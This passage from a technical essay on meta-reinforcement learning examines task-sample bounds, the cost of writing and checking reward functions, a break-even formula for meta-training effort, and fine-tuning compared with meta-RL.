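Here $|\Theta|$ is the volume of the space of task vectors and $C_d$ is a constant that depends on $d$. The exponent $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, describes how smoothly the probability density of tasks varies across this space. The theorem assumes that the density is bounded and smooth in this sense, that the bell curves have the best width, and that the program finds the optimal policy for the estimated distribution.

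The regret now grows only linearly with $T$, but the number of tasks grows exponentially with $d$. Putting a training goal in every tenth of a line takes 10 goals. Covering a square equally finely takes 100, a cube 1,000, and $d$ dimensions $10^d$. The table shows how many tasks are needed to reduce the last factor of the formula to 0.1 when $\alpha=1$, ignoring constants.

| Dimensions of task variation | Tasks for a factor of 0.1 | Increase needed to halve the factor, ignoring the logarithm |
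|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 9,000 | 8 times |
| 2 | About 117,000 | 16 times |
| 5 | About 190 million | 128 times |
| 10 | About 31 trillion | 4,096 times |

The bound depends on how many dimensions people use to describe the tasks. Writing out every transition and cost probability for 10 states, 5 actions and 2 costs takes 600 numbers, which makes the bound useless. If the tasks differ only in the position of a goal on a semicircle, one angle is enough to describe each task.

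Rimon and colleagues extended the theorem to tasks that vary mostly along $d'$ directions, where $d'$ is smaller than $d$. They find these directions with principal component analysis, a standard linear method. The exponent then depends on $d'$ instead of $d$, if similar vectors describe similar tasks. A second term accounts for variation outside those directions. It grows with $T^2$, so a small difference between tasks that the $d'$ directions miss can matter a lot over a long trial.

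In practice, dozens of training tasks can be enough for a problem with one dimension, where the table gives thousands even before the constants are included. Rimon and colleagues trained VariBAD on fixed sets of goals on the semicircle and tested it on 50 new ones. With 40 training goals, it performed nearly optimally. With 20 or 30, it did somewhat better when it also practiced on goals from a smoothed distribution, using rewards and transitions from a trained network. With 10, it failed with or without this extra practice.

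### What the bounds count

In all these theorems, $n$ is the number of tasks drawn from the task distribution, which can be much larger than the number of reward functions someone has to write. For example, a single reward function covers all 40 goals on the semicircle and would still be enough if there were 40 million.

The difference is just as large when the tasks come from a short list. Rimon and colleagues also derived a bound for a finite set of tasks, estimating each task's probability from how often it was drawn. For 100 possible tasks and a regret of at most a tenth of the maximum cost, the bound is between 80,000 and 90,000 draws. But these draws contain at most 100 different tasks, so people would write at most 100 reward functions. The repeated draws only help estimate how common each task is.

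Sampling cannot reduce the number of rewards a team must write when every kind of task needs its own reward. Suppose customers request 100 kinds of task equally often, and the team writes rewards for 45 of them. Then 55% of new requests are for kinds the agent has never practiced. To bring this down to 5%, the team would have to write rewards for 95 kinds. It could write fewer if some kinds were requested much more often than others, or if what the agent learns on one kind carried over to the rest.

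Meta-World's 45 training rewards were meant to test whether learning carries over in this way. The theorems cannot settle this, because Meta-World's designers chose the tasks by hand instead of drawing them from a distribution. It's also unclear what the dimension $d$ would be, since there is no obvious smooth path from pulling a lever to putting an object on a shelf. A team can use the bounds to decide how many goals to sample from a template, but not how many templates to write.

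### What it takes to write one good reward

The effort of writing a reward includes checking it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied RL to driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. In 13 of them, the reward included guidance on how to drive instead of only measuring the outcome, and two more were arguable cases.

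Such guidance can backfire. One of the rewards penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The guidance may still speed up learning, so a designer could easily mistake it for an improvement.

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for reward functions, including whether the reward ranks two drives the same way people do when everybody agrees which is better, and whether it implies a sensible attitude to risk. Most of the published rewards failed the tests in the first three checks. The team also examined ten of the papers more closely, usually by writing to the researchers. All eight groups that described how they had designed their reward had used trial and error. Only one of the ten papers fully specified the learning problem.

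The review covers driving, which is unusually hard to specify because it affects passengers, pedestrians, regulators and others who want different things. Deciding what counts as guidance also takes some judgment. The results are therefore reason for caution about experts' rewards in general, but they don't provide an error rate for simpler tasks such as moving a gripper to a point.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in computational experiments that a reward designed by trial and error can overfit to the learning algorithm and its settings. They also found signs of overfitting when they observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions. This is a particular problem for meta-training, because a designer would naturally tune each reward with an ordinary RL algorithm and then use them all to train a different learner.

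The experts also tended to judge each action in each state separately, whereas RL maximizes the sum of the rewards. Suppose the robot cook earns 1 for every second it holds a plate over the table and 5 for putting the plate down, which ends the episode. With ten seconds left, the robot earns 10 by holding the plate and only 5 by putting it down immediately, even though putting it down seems properly rewarded when 5 is compared with the 1 for a single second of holding.

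*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a metric for checking a reward function before training on it. The metric measures how well the function agrees with a person's preferences between sets of possible outcomes, so it depends on that person stating those preferences accurately. Collecting them also takes time.

A team can measure how much effort it takes to design each reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a user study that timed people as they designed rewards for grid-world navigation and measured the quality of those rewards. Participants saw the environments one at a time in one condition and all together in the other. A similar test on a team's own tasks would be more useful than a general figure, because rewards vary so much in difficulty.

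### The break-even point

Suppose it takes $D$ hours to choose and set up the task distribution and $c$ hours to write and check each of the $N$ training rewards. A new task then takes $t$ hours of human feedback with the meta-trained agent and $s$ hours of specification without it. After $M$ new tasks, the total is $D+Nc+Mt$ hours with meta-training and $Ms$ hours without. The effort is repaid after

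$$M=\frac{D+Nc}{s-t}$$

new tasks, provided that $t$ is less than $s$.

As an invented example, let $D=40$ hours and $c=s=8$ hours, so that specifying a reward takes a working day. Suppose each new task needs only one hour of feedback. If 45 training rewards were specified, the time saved exceeds the initial effort after 58 new tasks. If only one was specified, this takes 7 new tasks.

| Feedback on each new task | New tasks to repay 45 rewards | New tasks to repay one reward |
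|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 58 | 7 |
| 4 hours | 100 | 12 |
| 7 hours | 400 | 48 |
| 8 hours | Never | Never |

The last row describes the standard Meta-World tests, where each held-out task has its own full dense reward. In this case, meta-training never makes up for the work of writing the training rewards. It can still reduce the experience needed to learn each held-out task, which may be reason enough to use it if robots are slow or break easily.

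The column for a single reward usually overstates the savings. If one template covers all the training tasks, it probably covers many of the new ones too. Then $s$ is close to zero instead of eight hours, and there is almost nothing to save. The column applies only when the template doesn't work on the new task, for example because a customer's home lacks the laboratory's sensors.

The formula also assumes that adaptation always succeeds. If it succeeds with probability $p$, and someone has to write the full reward after each failure, the average saving per new task drops from $s-t$ to $ps-t$. With $p=0.4$, it takes 182 new tasks instead of 58 to recover the effort spent on the 45 rewards. Below $p=0.125$, that effort is never recovered. MAML succeeded about 40% of the time on the held-out tasks of ML45, where it had full dense rewards. With only an hour of feedback, it might do worse.

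An hour of feedback at one label per second gives only 3,600 labels, slightly fewer than MAML used for one gradient step on the cheetah. Methods that learn from sparse rewards, demonstrations or comparisons can lower $t$, but many rely on more informative feedback during training.

Several teams can share the initial work of specifying the 45 training rewards. If ten teams use the same agent, it saves as much work as the training rewards took after only about six new tasks per team. This works only if the teams' tasks resemble the training tasks, and each team may know only its own tasks.

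### Shared structure without meta-learning

Another argument in favor of meta-training is that related rewards have parts in common, so people shouldn't have to specify each one from scratch. We can express this in terms of description length. Let $L(R_i)$ be the length of the shortest description of reward $i$, and $L(R_i\mid B)$ its length for someone who already has a shared part $B$. Sharing shortens the total if

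$$L(B)+\sum_i L(R_i\mid B)<\sum_i L(R_i).$$

For example, 50 rewards of 40 lines each take 2,000 lines. With a library of 300 lines for common parts, such as gripping an object or approaching a point, each reward might take only 10 more lines, for a total of 800. (These numbers are also invented.)

But a designer can write this library by hand, and it helps ordinary RL just as much. Meta-World already reuses parts of one reward in many others. Reuse also makes it harder for meta-training to break even, because it saves time on rewards for new tasks as well as on the training rewards. If a library cuts both $c$ and $s$ from eight hours to two, and feedback still takes one hour, meta-training with 45 training rewards breaks even after 130 new tasks instead of 58.

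Meta-learning is more useful when people can't write down what the tasks have in common. Baxter argues that choosing a family of biases, which he calls the "hyper-bias", is often much easier than choosing the right bias. A person only has to assume that some useful set of features exists and supply a flexible network that can learn it from many tasks. For example, nobody knows how to write a library function for a comfortable walking pace, but a network might learn what most people find comfortable from earlier users' ratings.

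A learned prior of this kind can make the description of a new task very short. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely tasks takes about 10 bits of information, or ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers. If the task is not among the 1,000, no number of such answers will identify it. The network also needs rewards or ratings for the earlier tasks to learn the prior, so people must provide many long descriptions before they can use short ones.

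### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A simpler alternative to meta-RL is to train one policy on all the tasks with ordinary RL, then continue training it on the new task. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Mandi, Abbeel and James, 2022) compares this approach with three meta-RL methods, RL², PEARL and Reptile, on tasks where the agent sees images. Reptile, a relative of MAML, trains on one task for several steps and then moves the starting weights part of the way toward the resulting weights.

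| Benchmark | Training tasks | New tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinrun, a platform game | 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels | 20 levels, 2 million steps each | Fine-tuning did best, Reptile improved less, and RL² did not improve |
| RLBench, a robot arm | 10 tasks | One held-out task in each of five splits | Fine-tuning matched Reptile and did much better than PEARL and training from scratch |
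| Atari games | Up to 10 games | 5 games, 100,000 steps each | Results varied by game, and training from scratch was competitive |

On RLBench, rewards were sparse and each training task came with five demonstrations. The pretrained agents could learn new tasks with few or no demonstrations, whereas an agent trained from scratch benefited much more from them. Pretraining without meta-learning therefore reduced what people have to provide for a new task.

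Some features of the comparison favor fine-tuning. Mandi and colleagues chose tasks that an agent can tell apart from a single image, so it never has to infer its task from rewards. They suspect that PEARL failed because training did not require it to learn to interpret its own experience. By contrast, jointly pretrained policies adapted slowly in the MAML experiments, where the cheetah had to infer its direction from rewards. Mandi and colleagues also acknowledge that ten training tasks may be too few to learn representations that transfer well.

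Fine-tuning of this kind takes far more practice on the new task than the few episodes that meta-RL aims for. At one label per second, a person would need 28 hours to label 100,000 steps and 23 days to label 2 million, so a program has to compute the reward.

More recent results with language models are more favorable to meta-RL when the agent has only a few attempts. On Mastermind, for example, ORBIT did far better than a model trained with ordinary RL on the same training games. But the ordinary RL model wasn't fine-tuned on Mastermind, so the experiment doesn't show how well fine-tuning would have worked.

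Pretraining followed by fine-tuning also needs rewards for its training tasks. If both approaches use the same tasks, $D$, $N$ and $c$ are equal, so meta-RL saves specification effort only if it needs less human feedback on the new task than fine-tuning does. When a program already computes the new task's reward, this advantage disappears, and the choice depends on computing time and how much practice the agent can get.
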